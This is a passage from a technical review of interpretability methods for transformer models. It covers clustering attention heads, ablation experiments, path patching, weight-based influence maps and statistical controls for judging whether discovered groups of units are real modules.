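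Loss is also a problematic measure in these tests, because random ablations tended to improve it. An average loss of about 6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400 for the correct token, yet the models' top choice was right 28% of the time. The models must therefore have been confidently wrong on many of the remaining prompts. Removing heads can make such predictions less confident, which lowers the average loss even if the heads were useful.

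### The mixture-of-experts failure

On synthetic text, OLMoE's clusters matched the head labels about as well as those of the dense models, with an ARI of 0.193. On natural text, the match disappeared. OLMoE's ARI was 0.006, compared with 0.199 for OLMo and 0.350 for Pythia. OLMoE's heads may still have formed groups on natural text, but any such groups did not follow the labels.

Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts process a token, so pooling all the prompts obscures the pattern. To test this, Xu described each prompt by its 1,024 routing weights (64 experts in each of 16 layers), sorted the prompts into four sets with k-means, and fitted a separate Ising model to each set. The ARI rose to 0.191 in one set of 637 prompts but was at most 0.083 in the other three.

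Taking the best of four fits biases the ARI upward, so Xu repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the prompts. The best ARI averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035, and never exceeded 0.151. The real value was 3.05 standard deviations above that average. This sensible null model makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that routing is responsible. The 637 prompts were also much easier for the model, with an average loss of 4.20 against 7.65 for the rest, so dividing the prompts by difficulty might have worked as well.

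Xu then clustered the heads in this set again and chose the most isolated community, which had 22 heads in eight layers. Only two of the 22 had a label, and the result that beat the null was about agreement with labels, so it is poor evidence for this community.

Ablating the 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 prompts and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random sets lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. If the community served a function specific to its own prompts, removing it should have raised the loss on them. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise, and that they add less of it on the easier prompts.

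Some heads interfere with a task. *Causal Head Gating* sorts the heads of Llama 3 models into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones, and Kadem and Zheng report that ablating one head improved accuracy by 12 percentage points on certain inputs. But Xu's three measures give conflicting results for the 22 heads. On the 637 prompts, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, although the paper lists it as a change in the wrong direction. The loss improved because the logits of competing tokens fell further.

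The models differ less sharply when they are compared on the same measure. By the target logit, which Xu prefers, ablating the OLMoE community does more specific damage (z = −3.0) than ablating the OLMo community that passed on synthetic text (−2.7). By loss, OLMoE's community clearly fails, but ablating Pythia's natural-text community hardly raises the loss. Accuracy is probably the fairest measure here, and by accuracy Pythia's community passes, while ablating OLMoE's does no more damage than ablating random heads. OLMoE is therefore still a counterexample, though a weaker one, because its cluster beat a careful statistical null but ablation gave no good reason to think it was a module.

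The failure does not apply to all of OLMoE's heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu mean-ablated five OLMoE heads that attend to the right name in the IOI task. Accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 points for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

An ablation that does no harm, or even helps, can also hide a backup. In Pythia, removing five heads that attend to the right name raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing five that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. Removing both sets lowered it by 53, which is 27 points more than the separate effects add up to (an interaction of 53 − 33 + 7 = +27). Someone who tested only the first set would have concluded that it interferes with the task. Xu did not test the 22 OLMoE heads together with any other group.

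### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also asked whether a head's attention pattern shows when the head starts to matter. Pythia and the OLMo models have public checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Xu took heads with a certain label in the finished model and ablated the same heads in earlier checkpoints.

The table gives each head's selectivity and participation ratio. A head needs a selectivity of at least 30 to get a label. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions a head's output spans across prompts. It is 1 if the output always points the same way and 4 if it is spread evenly over four directions. Researchers sometimes take a high ratio as a sign that a head does specialised work.

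| Checkpoint (training tokens) | Final label | Selectivity | Participation ratio | z, accuracy | z, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2 billion | First token | 0.6 | 11.4 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion | First token | 3.1 | 12.2 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| OLMoE, 20 billion | First token | 4.6 | 54.5 | −8.4 | +2.4 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | First token | 29.6 | 37.9 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion | First token | 187 | 31.7 | −5.8 | −0.1 |
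| Pythia, 1 billion | Previous token | 74 | 32 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

The first three rows are Xu's cases of function without the pattern. After 2 billion training tokens, the OLMo heads that later became first-token heads did not yet attend especially to the first token, but ablating them lowered accuracy far more than ablating random heads did. In OLMoE, selectivity later rose sixfold between two checkpoints, while the accuracy lost to ablation stayed almost the same. In the last row, the reverse case, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a sharp pattern and a high participation ratio, but removing them did not reduce accuracy and improved the loss.

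These results show that neither number reliably indicates importance. The claim that a function came before its pattern needs more evidence. The heads mattered early on, but they may have been doing something else then and taken up the first-token pattern later, perhaps when that earlier work was no longer needed. Xu's test can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't establish what the heads were doing.

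The Pythia case may be an example of serial dependence. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so a previous-token head could have its final pattern before anything downstream uses it. It is also unclear which heads Xu ablated. If four-fifths of OLMo's 256 heads fall in the first-token class, only about 49 remain, too few for a control of equal size. Xu presumably ablated only some of the class, and the result may depend on which ones.

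The evidence from the finished models is cleaner. When Xu mean-ablated the previous-token heads during the IOI task, accuracy fell by 82 points in Pythia but rose by 6 in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. Evidently, heads with the same attention pattern can be essential to a task in one model and unhelpful in another.

### How much of the result comes from the design

Xu's clustering does not use labels, but Xu acknowledges using them to choose k and the candidate, so the full procedure is not label-free. In some places, the labels also provided little information. For example, only one of the nine heads in Pythia's natural-text community had a label, so the community's purity was automatically 100%.

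Xu ablated only five of the 40 communities, one from each clustering, chosen for their high scores. All four chosen from the dense models passed, but this doesn't show whether the other communities in those models would. Xu also based the size limits on the OLMo synthetic community rather than fixing them in advance, and Pythia's 25-head community exceeds the paper's limit of 12 for that model.

The ablations used the same prompts as the clustering, so they did not test the groups on fresh data. With only five controls, a random set of heads would beat all of them one time in six. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) used 1,024 random sets of eight heads in its study of head roles. Zero ablation is also a weakness because early layers may contain many heads that mainly add a constant vector. Xu acknowledges that another ablation method could change the contrast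 between dense and mixture-of-experts models, and repeating the five tests with mean ablation would take little compute.

The communities also differed between synthetic and natural text. Within one model, the two clusterings had an ARI of between 0.00 and 0.15, which is close to chance. Heads may form different groups for different inputs, but with this many noisy couplings, two batches of the same kind of text might also produce different clusterings. Xu doesn't report that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of text.

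### Other work on groups of heads

Nobody appears to have independently repeated Xu's clustering. In the closest study, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used weights to find communities of heads. Mean-ablating one community removed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's copying ability, compared with 1.9% for matched controls. This supports the idea that heads form groups that ablation can confirm, but it isn't evidence that co-activation can find them.

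The same goes for a cluster of heads that carry positional information, in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Removing the positional part of their output raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 for removing the same directions from other heads in the layer and 0.0011 for random directions. The effect was small but specific, and largest for tokens inside numbers.

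*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) used activity to measure how much information pairs of heads convey together that neither head conveys alone, then ranked every head by this measure. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating the top-ranked heads harms performance on complex tasks more than ablating the bottom-ranked ones. Activity can therefore help predict which heads matter, but a ranking does not divide them into groups.

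*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports the most favourable results for co-activation. It grouped autoencoder features that were active together on a few prompts about topics such as countries and their capitals. Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it could make the model answer as if the prompt had named a different country or relation. The researchers chose the concepts beforehand, so they knew which behaviour to compare each group with. Shilov and colleagues grouped Llama's neurons by activation alone, without preselected concepts, and the groups explained no more prompts than shuffled ones.

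## Tracing pathways across layers

The groupings described so far don't show which group feeds into another, even when co-activation or shared influence places two groups close together on a map. To find out, researchers ablate a unit and record the effect on units in later layers as well as on the prediction.

### From groups to a directed map

The results go into an influence matrix, with one row and one column per unit:

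M(i, j) = average over prompts of | h_j(x) − h_j(x, i ablated) | / s_j

Here h_j(x) is the activation of unit j on prompt x, and s_j is its standard deviation across prompts. Dividing by s_j makes units with large and small activations comparable. In one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so M(i, j) is zero unless j comes after i. A pathway appears as a chain of large entries, from i to j, from j to k and so on.

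Ablating one unit fills a whole row of the matrix, because a single run gives that unit's effect on every later unit. A matrix for n units therefore takes n ablations per prompt, far fewer than ablating every pair of units.

The entry for two groups G and H is the average change in H's units when all of G is ablated together. Adding up the entries for G's members would give the wrong answer if they compensate for one another when ablated separately. Arrows between groups can also run both ways, even though arrows between units run only one way. For example, the six neurons that promote words after "an" lie in layers 2 to 14, so a group in layer 10 could receive input from some of them and send output to others. Splitting each group by layer avoids these two-way arrows.

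The matrix also depends on the prompts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares influence between four sites in Gemma and Qwen models under different written instructions. It shifts each source up and down by two standardised units, measures the resulting difference at the recipient, and divides by the total size of the shift. Each entry is therefore the change in the recipient per unit of change in the source. This study uses labels, because the directions of the shifts come from known facts in the prompts, but an unlabelled study could use the same calculation.

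### Direct and indirect influence

A large entry for units i and j may reflect influence that passes through other units, so it does not mean that j receives i's output directly.

Suppose unit A has an activation of 1, B computes 2 × A, and C computes A + B. C therefore equals 3. Replacing A with 0 can affect C by two routes:

| Intervention | B | C | Fall in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | – |
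| Replace A everywhere | 0 | 0 | 3 (total) |
| Replace A only where C reads it, and hold B at 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (direct) |
| Replace A only where B reads it | 0 | 1 | 2 (indirect) |

If every unit is linear, the total influence is the sum over all routes, with the strengths multiplied along each route. If D is the matrix of direct influences, with signs kept, the total is D + D² + D³ and so on, with powers up to the number of layers. In the example this gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

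Nonlinear units break this rule. Suppose C instead computes A + B − 2 and outputs zero when the result is negative. C now starts at 1, and each of the three interventions lowers it to 0. The direct and indirect effects sum to 2, but the total effect is only 1, because C needs both inputs to stay above 0.

Path patching is the experiment that separates the routes in a real model. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it, the procedure has four steps:

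1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original value.
3. Save the input that reaches the receiver in that run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver the saved input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the output.

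The meaning of "direct" depends on what the experimenter freezes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that this procedure freezes heads but lets the MLPs recompute. If B in the example were an MLP, the measured effect of A on C would be 3 instead of 1. To map neurons, the experimenter would have to freeze the MLP neurons too.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream. The final value is

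f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where the four x's are copies of the same input, one for each path. Changing only x₃ tests the path through both layers and leaves the other three alone. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, so GPT-2 small, with 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks, has about 17 million even before we separate heads, neurons or token positions. Researchers therefore need some other way of choosing which paths to test.

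### How much of a known pathway the test confirms

The best-known pathway in transformers runs from a previous-token head to an induction head. When a text contains "so bad" and later "so", the previous-token head marks "bad" as coming after "so". The induction head then attends to a word with that mark and copies it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each, trained on web text.

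An induction head takes three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. In the simplest account, the query and value come straight from the tokens, and the key comes only from the previous-token head. To test this account, the researchers kept these paths intact and replaced the activations on all other paths into the two induction heads with activations from unrelated text. They scored each claim from 0%, which is no better than claiming that the induction heads don't matter, to 100%, which means that the loss on every token stays the same.

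| Claim | Simplest account | With extra paths for the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The extra paths run through other first-layer heads that attend to the token and pass on a transformed copy of it. The key hardly improved, so the researchers inferred that it also depends on information from earlier words.

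The score is strict, because errors in opposite directions on different tokens do not cancel. The model is also tiny and from 2023. Even so, the simplest form of a well-understood pathway accounted for less than a third of the heads' effect, so finding two strongly linked units does not mean we have found everything that passes between their layers.

### Mapping every feature in one layer

The most complete influence map so far is in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, by Ihor Kendiukhov. The paper studies Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer whose tokens are genes rather than words and which was trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells.

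The units are sparse autoencoder features, 4,608 in each layer. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 layer-5 features that were active often enough, one at a time, in 20 cells, and measured the change in every feature of layers 6, 11 and 17. He counted an effect as an edge only if its absolute Cohen's d (the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation) was above 0.5 and its consistency score was above 0.7.

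This gave 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of those possible. Layer 6 received 49.8% of them, layer 11 received 31.8% and layer 17 received 18.4%, so the effects faded with distance. The layers in between were recomputed, so these edges measure total influence. The influence of layer 5 on layer 17, for example, may pass through any of the 11 layers between them.

Features had 343 edges on average, with a median of 284. Only 72 features (1.8%) had over 1,000, and the largest had 2,138. Kendiukhov calls this distribution heavy-tailed and suggests that these hubs are bottlenecks. But the tail is fairly mild. The largest hub has about six times the average number of edges, and the 72 hubs together account for at most 11% of all edges. Edge counts also don't show that information has to pass through a hub. A feature that is active more often, or that adds a larger vector to the stream, would probably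 have more edges even if it weren't a bottleneck. Ablating random directions of the same size would help to distinguish these effects from a special role for hubs.

Of the 20 largest hubs, 8 (40%) had no match in databases of gene functions. Kendiukhov presents this as a sign that earlier work, which traced only well-annotated features, was biased. However, 46% of all features lacked a match, so hubs were no more likely to lack one than other features. The result still supports mapping without labels, because a search limited to annotated features would have missed those 8 hubs.

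### Pairs and triples of features

Kendiukhov also ablated features in pairs and in eight sets of three. For pairs, the joint effect averaged 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. For sets of three features with related functions, it was 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and 7 were larger. He concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

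The falling ratio is weak evidence for that, because overlap alone would make it fall. Features that overlap completely give a ratio of 0.5 for two and 0.33 for three. If each feature has an effect of 1, the reported ratios give a combined effect of about 1.5 for each pair and 1.8 for all three. The overlaps between pairs alone would predict about 1.5 for all three, so the three-way interaction term is slightly positive.

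A joint effect smaller than the sum of the features' individual effects also indicates shared dependence among the features, not backup. Each set of three had one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may be steps in the same pathway. Path patching could test this.

The one set that mixed two biological functions had a ratio of 0.56, as low as the sets with a single function. This suggests that part of the overlap comes from how the model or the measure responds to any large disturbance.

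The design is the main thing that carries over to language models. The full map took 17.7 hours on a laptop because the program saved the unablated activations once and reused them. The edge counts, hubs and ratios may not carry over, since Geneformer has 316 million parameters, takes genes as input and was the only model tested. The results also depend on the thresholds. An earlier map of 30 selected features had 1,737 edges per feature, about five times as many as the full map, but it covered 12 later layers instead of 3. Per layer, the counts are much closer, at 145 edges per feature in the earlier map and 114 in the full map.

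### Possible channels in the weights

Running the model is not the only way to draw arrows. A unit can influence a later one directly only if it writes to the residual stream in a direction that the later one reads, and both directions are fixed in the weights. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang measures this match with a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / ( ‖R‖ × ‖W‖ )

W is the matrix through which the earlier unit writes, R is the matrix through which the later unit reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, each matrix is a single vector, and C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. C is 1 if the second neuron reads exactly the direction the first writes, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular.

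If the directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so C² averages 0.0013 and C is typically around 0.036. The same chance level applies to heads and neurons, so their values of C can be compared.

Wang computed the coefficient for every possible pair in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Head pairs have three channels, one each for the later head's queries, keys and values. On average across these channels, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in untrained models. Many were below chance. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above chance and 34% below for keys, compared with 25% above and 65% below for values.

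In a trained network, a pair of heads can easily be far from chance. In two Pythia models, most pairs were above chance for queries and keys after 1,000 training steps, which may only mean that many heads had begun using the same few directions. Wang therefore drew an edge only if a pair stood out from other pairs with the same channel and the same distance between layers. This left 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 possible edges, or 3.7%. The cut-off assumes that most pairs are ordinary, so 3.7% is not an estimate of how many channels the model uses.

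The strongest edges included a known pathway. For each of the five main induction heads, the earlier head most strongly coupled to its keys was L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), a previous-token head. Finding this pathway did not require choosing copying as the behaviour to look for.

### Five communities of heads

Wang then ignored the direction of the edges and clustered the heads. The main partition had five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Each community covers at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so edges between communities can run both ways.

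The modularity score was 0.283. The best division of a random graph with the same number of heads and links would typically score about 0.27, by the approximation of Guimerà and colleagues, so the score alone is little evidence of real groups. Rerunning the algorithm with other random seeds gave similar communities, but this only tests the algorithm, because the weights were the same each time.

The better evidence is the mean ablation mentioned earlier, which removed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's copying ability. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Copying ability is the fall in loss from the first block to the second, and it was 12.4 before any ablation. The ablated community has 30 heads, including all five induction heads, and ablating parts of it gives a breakdown:

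| Heads ablated | Number | Copying destroyed | Random controls, median | Random controls, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The controls had the same number of heads in each layer as the ablated set.

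Removing the five known induction heads eliminates 60.8% of the ability. If the other 25 heads are removed first, 27.1% of the ability remains, and removing the five as well takes away another 21.8 percentage points. Neither 60.8% nor 21.8% is the five heads' "true" share, because the two groups depend on each other.

The clearest sign of backup is between L4H11 and the other 24 heads. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% and removing the 24 destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%, which is 57.5 points more than the sum of the two separate effects. Removing the 24 alone does no more damage than removing some random sets, one of which destroyed 36.1%. The pathway from L4H11 to the induction heads exists in the weights, but other heads can evidently do the same work when L4H11 is missing.

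Wang takes the gap between 60.8% and 94.7% as evidence of redundant machinery outside the induction heads. Part of the gap may come from defining the induction heads as the five heads with the highest scores on an attention test, since the sixth or seventh may also be an induction head. Some of the other 25 heads may also supply the induction heads with input, which would make them earlier steps in the same pathway rather than alternatives to it.

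The effect was as clear in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads destroyed 93.4% and controls destroyed 2.0%. The top five induction heads there destroyed only 4.7% on their own. The larger models are harder to judge. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads and destroyed 97.1%. Layer-matched controls destroyed 90.5%, but about half of their heads came from the community itself. Controls from outside the community, which were not matched by layer, destroyed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, random sets did almost as much damage as the community, so Wang does not count that model as evidence.

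Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known in advance. The other four are still candidates.

### Why a possible channel is not a used one

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". For two neurons, the difference is easy to write down. If the first neuron's activation changes by Δa, the direct change in the second neuron's input is

Δa × (r · w) / σ

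where w is the vector the first neuron writes, r is the vector the second reads, and σ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream on that prompt. The coupling coefficient captures only the angle between r and w. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and σ is 1. A pair with a coupling of 0.5 carries nothing if the first neuron's activation never changes. A pair with a coupling of 0.05 changes the second neuron's input by 5 if the first neuron's activation changes by 100.

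Even a change that reaches the second neuron may have no effect if that neuron stays inactive. With attention heads, the later head must also attend to the position where the earlier one wrote.

*Talking Heads* (2024) illustrates how hard it is to infer a head's function from a channel between heads. It found a layer-8 head strongly coupled to the attention of a layer-9 head that copies words to the output. The coupling suggested that the layer-8 head changes what the layer-9 head attends to, but the study could not determine what the layer-8 head does.

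Strong channels seem to be used more often than weak ones. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a coupling of at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The correlation could come from a common cause rather than from the coupling.

Wang used the weights to rank GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000 neurons reduced the model's copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%. The weights are therefore a useful guide to which connections to test first, but the neurons' influence on these heads is spread across too many connections for a short list of the strongest ones to capture it.

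### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Whole layers are much coarser units, but there are so few of them that researchers can measure every arrow. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this while models solved school mathematics problems. If layer l normally adds the vector u to the stream and adds u′ after an intervention on an earlier layer s, the influence is

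D(s, l) = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

The influence of layer s on a later layer l was measured in two main ways. Skipping layer s and recomputing all the layers after it gives the total influence. Subtracting layer s's contribution from the input of layer l alone, and recomputing only layer l, gives the direct influence.

Both measures were largest when s was a middle layer, and the same broad pattern appeared in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Skipping a layer only while the model read the question also changed the model's computation as it wrote the answer, so some pathways run from earlier tokens to later ones.

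Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers turn words into more abstract relations. The influence measure alone supports only the weaker claim that later layers are sensitive to what the middle layers write. A layer that writes a longer vector will tend to cause a larger disturbance regardless of what the vector contains, so subtracting random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

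The researchers also cite earlier work in which skipping or merging layers did little harm on many tasks, although multi-step mathematics suffered more. Layers that can be skipped are not necessarily interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026), whose full title calls layer redundancy "protocol-dependent", distinguishes between deleting a layer, replacing its weights with a copy of another layer's, and swapping the positions of two layers in models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

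A toy model with two layers that act on the number 3 shows how the results can differ:

| First layer, second layer | Normal output | Delete the first | Replace the first with a copy of the second | Exchange them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, add 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 0, add 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Add 1, double | 8 | 6 | 12 | 7 |

Deleting one of the identical layers in the first row changes the output, while deleting a layer in the second row does not, even though the layers there differ.

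Exchanging neighbouring layers is the most informative of the three for tracing pathways. It stops the first layer's output from reaching the second, but both layers still contribute to everything above them. If the prediction hardly changes, the first layer probably has little direct influence on the second. If it changes a lot, the cause is less clear, because the exchange also feeds the second layer's output into the first, which never happens in the normal model.

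### Edges that hubs and self-repair create or hide

A hub can fill an influence matrix with indirect edges. Suppose 100 units each feed one hub, and the hub feeds 1,000 later units. There are 1,100 direct edges, but the total-influence matrix can show up to 101,100 because each of the 100 units also affects everything the hub affects. Clustering that matrix would group the 100 units together because of the hub, even if they have nothing else in common. Measuring the influence again with the hub frozen removes these indirect edges.

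Some hubs may not pass on any information. Zeroing a unit with a large constant output can change the rescaled input of every later unit, which makes the unit look like a hub. Mean ablation mostly avoids this problem.

Self-repair can hide real edges. Suppose A adds 2.0 to C's input, and a backup unit K between them adds 1.9, but only when A is missing. Ablating A then changes C's input by only 0.1, so the edge from A to C disappears from the map even though the intact model uses it. An edge from A to K appears instead, because ablating A activates K. Ablating K alone changes nothing, so the map shows no edge from K to C.

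Freezing K while ablating A restores A's direct effect of 2.0. Ablating K when A is already ablated reveals the edge from K to C. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing the total and direct effects for each pair of units. A small total effect with a large direct one suggests self-repair or two routes that cancel. If the total effect is large but there is almost no direct effect, that suggests the influence passes through other units.

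## Testing a map without interpreting it

Researchers can test a structural map without knowing what any of its groups does. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. A test is weaker if a map could more easily pass it for the wrong reason.

| Test | What it rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random controls | Any group of this size in these layers would do as much damage | A random collection of influential units |
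| Shuffled memberships | The units matter however we group them | Groups that the architecture produces without training |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the method create the pattern by themselves | Accidents of one sample or one training run |
| New prompts and new training runs | Those accidents | A side effect of the replacement value |
| Several types of ablation | Side effects of one replacement value | Groups that fit single ablations but predict nothing else |
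| Prediction of unseen joint ablations | Groups that only describe the data behind them | A rival map that predicts equally well |
| Recovery of planted structure | A method that misses modules even when they exist | A method that works only on artificial networks |

The order is approximate because the tests catch different errors, so a map could pass a later test but fail an earlier one. Also, the planted-structure test checks the clustering method rather than any particular map.

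### How many controls a claim needs

Suppose a researcher ablates a community and N random groups, and b of the random groups do at least as much damage as the community. The permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false alarms at the intended level. If the community is no different from the controls, each of the N + 1 groups is equally likely to do the most damage, so the community has a 1/(N + 1) chance of ranking first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6 with five random groups, 1/20 with 19 and 1/100 with 99.

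Researchers often use five random sets for comparison. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ablated circuits for grammatical agreement in GPT-2 and compared each with five random sets of neurons of the same size. Only ablating the circuits did substantial damage. This is good evidence of a large effect, but with five random sets, a p-value based on ranks alone cannot fall below about 0.17.

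A z-score can look far more impressive because it assumes that the controls follow a normal distribution. Even if they do, a standard deviation estimated from only five of them is uncertain. A z-score of 2.7 normally corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.0035, but allowing for the uncertainty from five controls raises the p-value to about 0.035.

### Matching the controls

Random control groups should match the tested group in at least size and layer. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) drew 100 random groups for each group of neurons it tested, which is plenty, but matched them only on size. The tested neurons could still have differed from the controls in other ways, such as how often they were active.

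Activation frequency matters because zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes very little. Suppose a community has ten neurons that are each active on 30% of tokens, while typical neurons in the same layers are active on 2%. On an average token, ablating the community switches off three active neurons, while ablating a random group of ten switches off 0.2. Ablating the community will probably do more damage even if its members are unrelated. To control for this, a researcher can sort each layer's neurons into bins by activation frequency and form the random group by swapping each community member for a random neuron from the same bin.

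Researchers can also choose control units that each do about as much damage alone as the units in the community. Any remaining difference must then come from how the units interact. This control is better for testing whether the units work together, but wrong for testing whether the community is important, because it removes differences in individual importance. Very close matching can also leave too few suitable units, so that the control sets start to overlap with the community or with each other.

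### Correcting for many communities

If a map has 40 communities, none of them real, and each is tested at a threshold of p = 0.05, we expect two to pass. The chance that at least one passes is 87% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00125. Each community needs at least 799 controls to reach that threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below 5% if the tests are independent. With 99 controls per community, no p-value can be below 0.01. The procedure accepts either none of the 40 communities or at least eight, because 0.05 × k/40 only reaches 0.01 at k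 = 8.

Researchers who report only their best community need to compare it with the best community from each null map. They can build 99 null maps and see whether the real best beats the best from all 99. Xu used the same logic with random divisions of OLMoE's prompts, taking the best of four fits each time.

This correction is still needed when the chosen community is tested on fresh prompts. Fresh prompts remove the noise that helped the community get chosen, but random groups also differ in how much damage they really do. The most damaging of 40 random groups will probably still do more damage on new prompts than most other random groups.

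### Lesioning clusters in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues applied many of these statistics to image classifiers. They clustered neurons by their weights or by their correlated activity, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each subcluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. The networks they studied are now outdated, but few later studies of transformers have been as careful about controls.

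They defined a subcluster's importance as the fall in test accuracy when they removed it. To summarise a whole network, they converted each subcluster's rank among the 20 sets into a number p between 0.025 (most damaging) and 0.975, and calculated the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p

The sum runs over the n subclusters. F averages 0.98 if the subclusters are no different from random sets, and it would reach 3.69 if every subcluster did more damage than all its controls. A separate effect measure averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from a subcluster and μ is the average damage from its controls. A value of 1 means a typical subcluster does as much damage as a random set.

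The table gives results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. For all but the two ImageNet networks, the Fisher statistics are averages over five training runs.

| Network and data | Importance, F | Importance, effect | Class range, F | Visualisation, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
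| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |

In every row, more subclusters ranked near the top for importance than we would expect by chance, but in three of the five, ablating the typical subcluster did less damage than ablating a random set. Both can be true because the logarithm gives top ranks far more influence. If half the subclusters did more damage than all 19 of their controls and the other half did less than all of theirs, F would be 1.86. A significant result for a whole map therefore shows that some of its communities matter, but not which ones.

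Hod and colleagues also measured coherence, meaning how consistently a subcluster's neurons respond to the same features of the input. Two of their three measures depend on class labels. One is the range of accuracy losses across classes. The other is how confidently the network classifies an image generated to excite the subcluster as strongly as possible. By these measures, the subclusters almost never beat the controls.

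The third measure, the visualisation score, is how strongly the generated image excites the whole subcluster. It needs no labels, and Hod and colleagues found that it was reliably higher for the subclusters. The measure is partly circular for clusters based on activity, since one image can more easily excite neurons that already fire together. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, F was 2.34 and 2.67 for the two activity-based clusterings but 1.46 and 1.00 for the two weight-based ones. On ImageNet the two kinds scored about equally, so circularity can't fully explain the higher scores.

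The clusters might just be groups of near-copies of the same neuron. Hod and colleagues argue against this using VGG networks trained without regularisation, which should have fewer copies. But the paper reports identical figures for the lesion and visualisation measures in those networks. One set is presumably a copying error, which makes the argument hard to assess.

### Shuffled members and untrained networks

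If a community does better than shuffled versions like those Shilov and colleagues used in Llama, its result depends at least partly on the grouping. However, that grouping might still come from the architecture.

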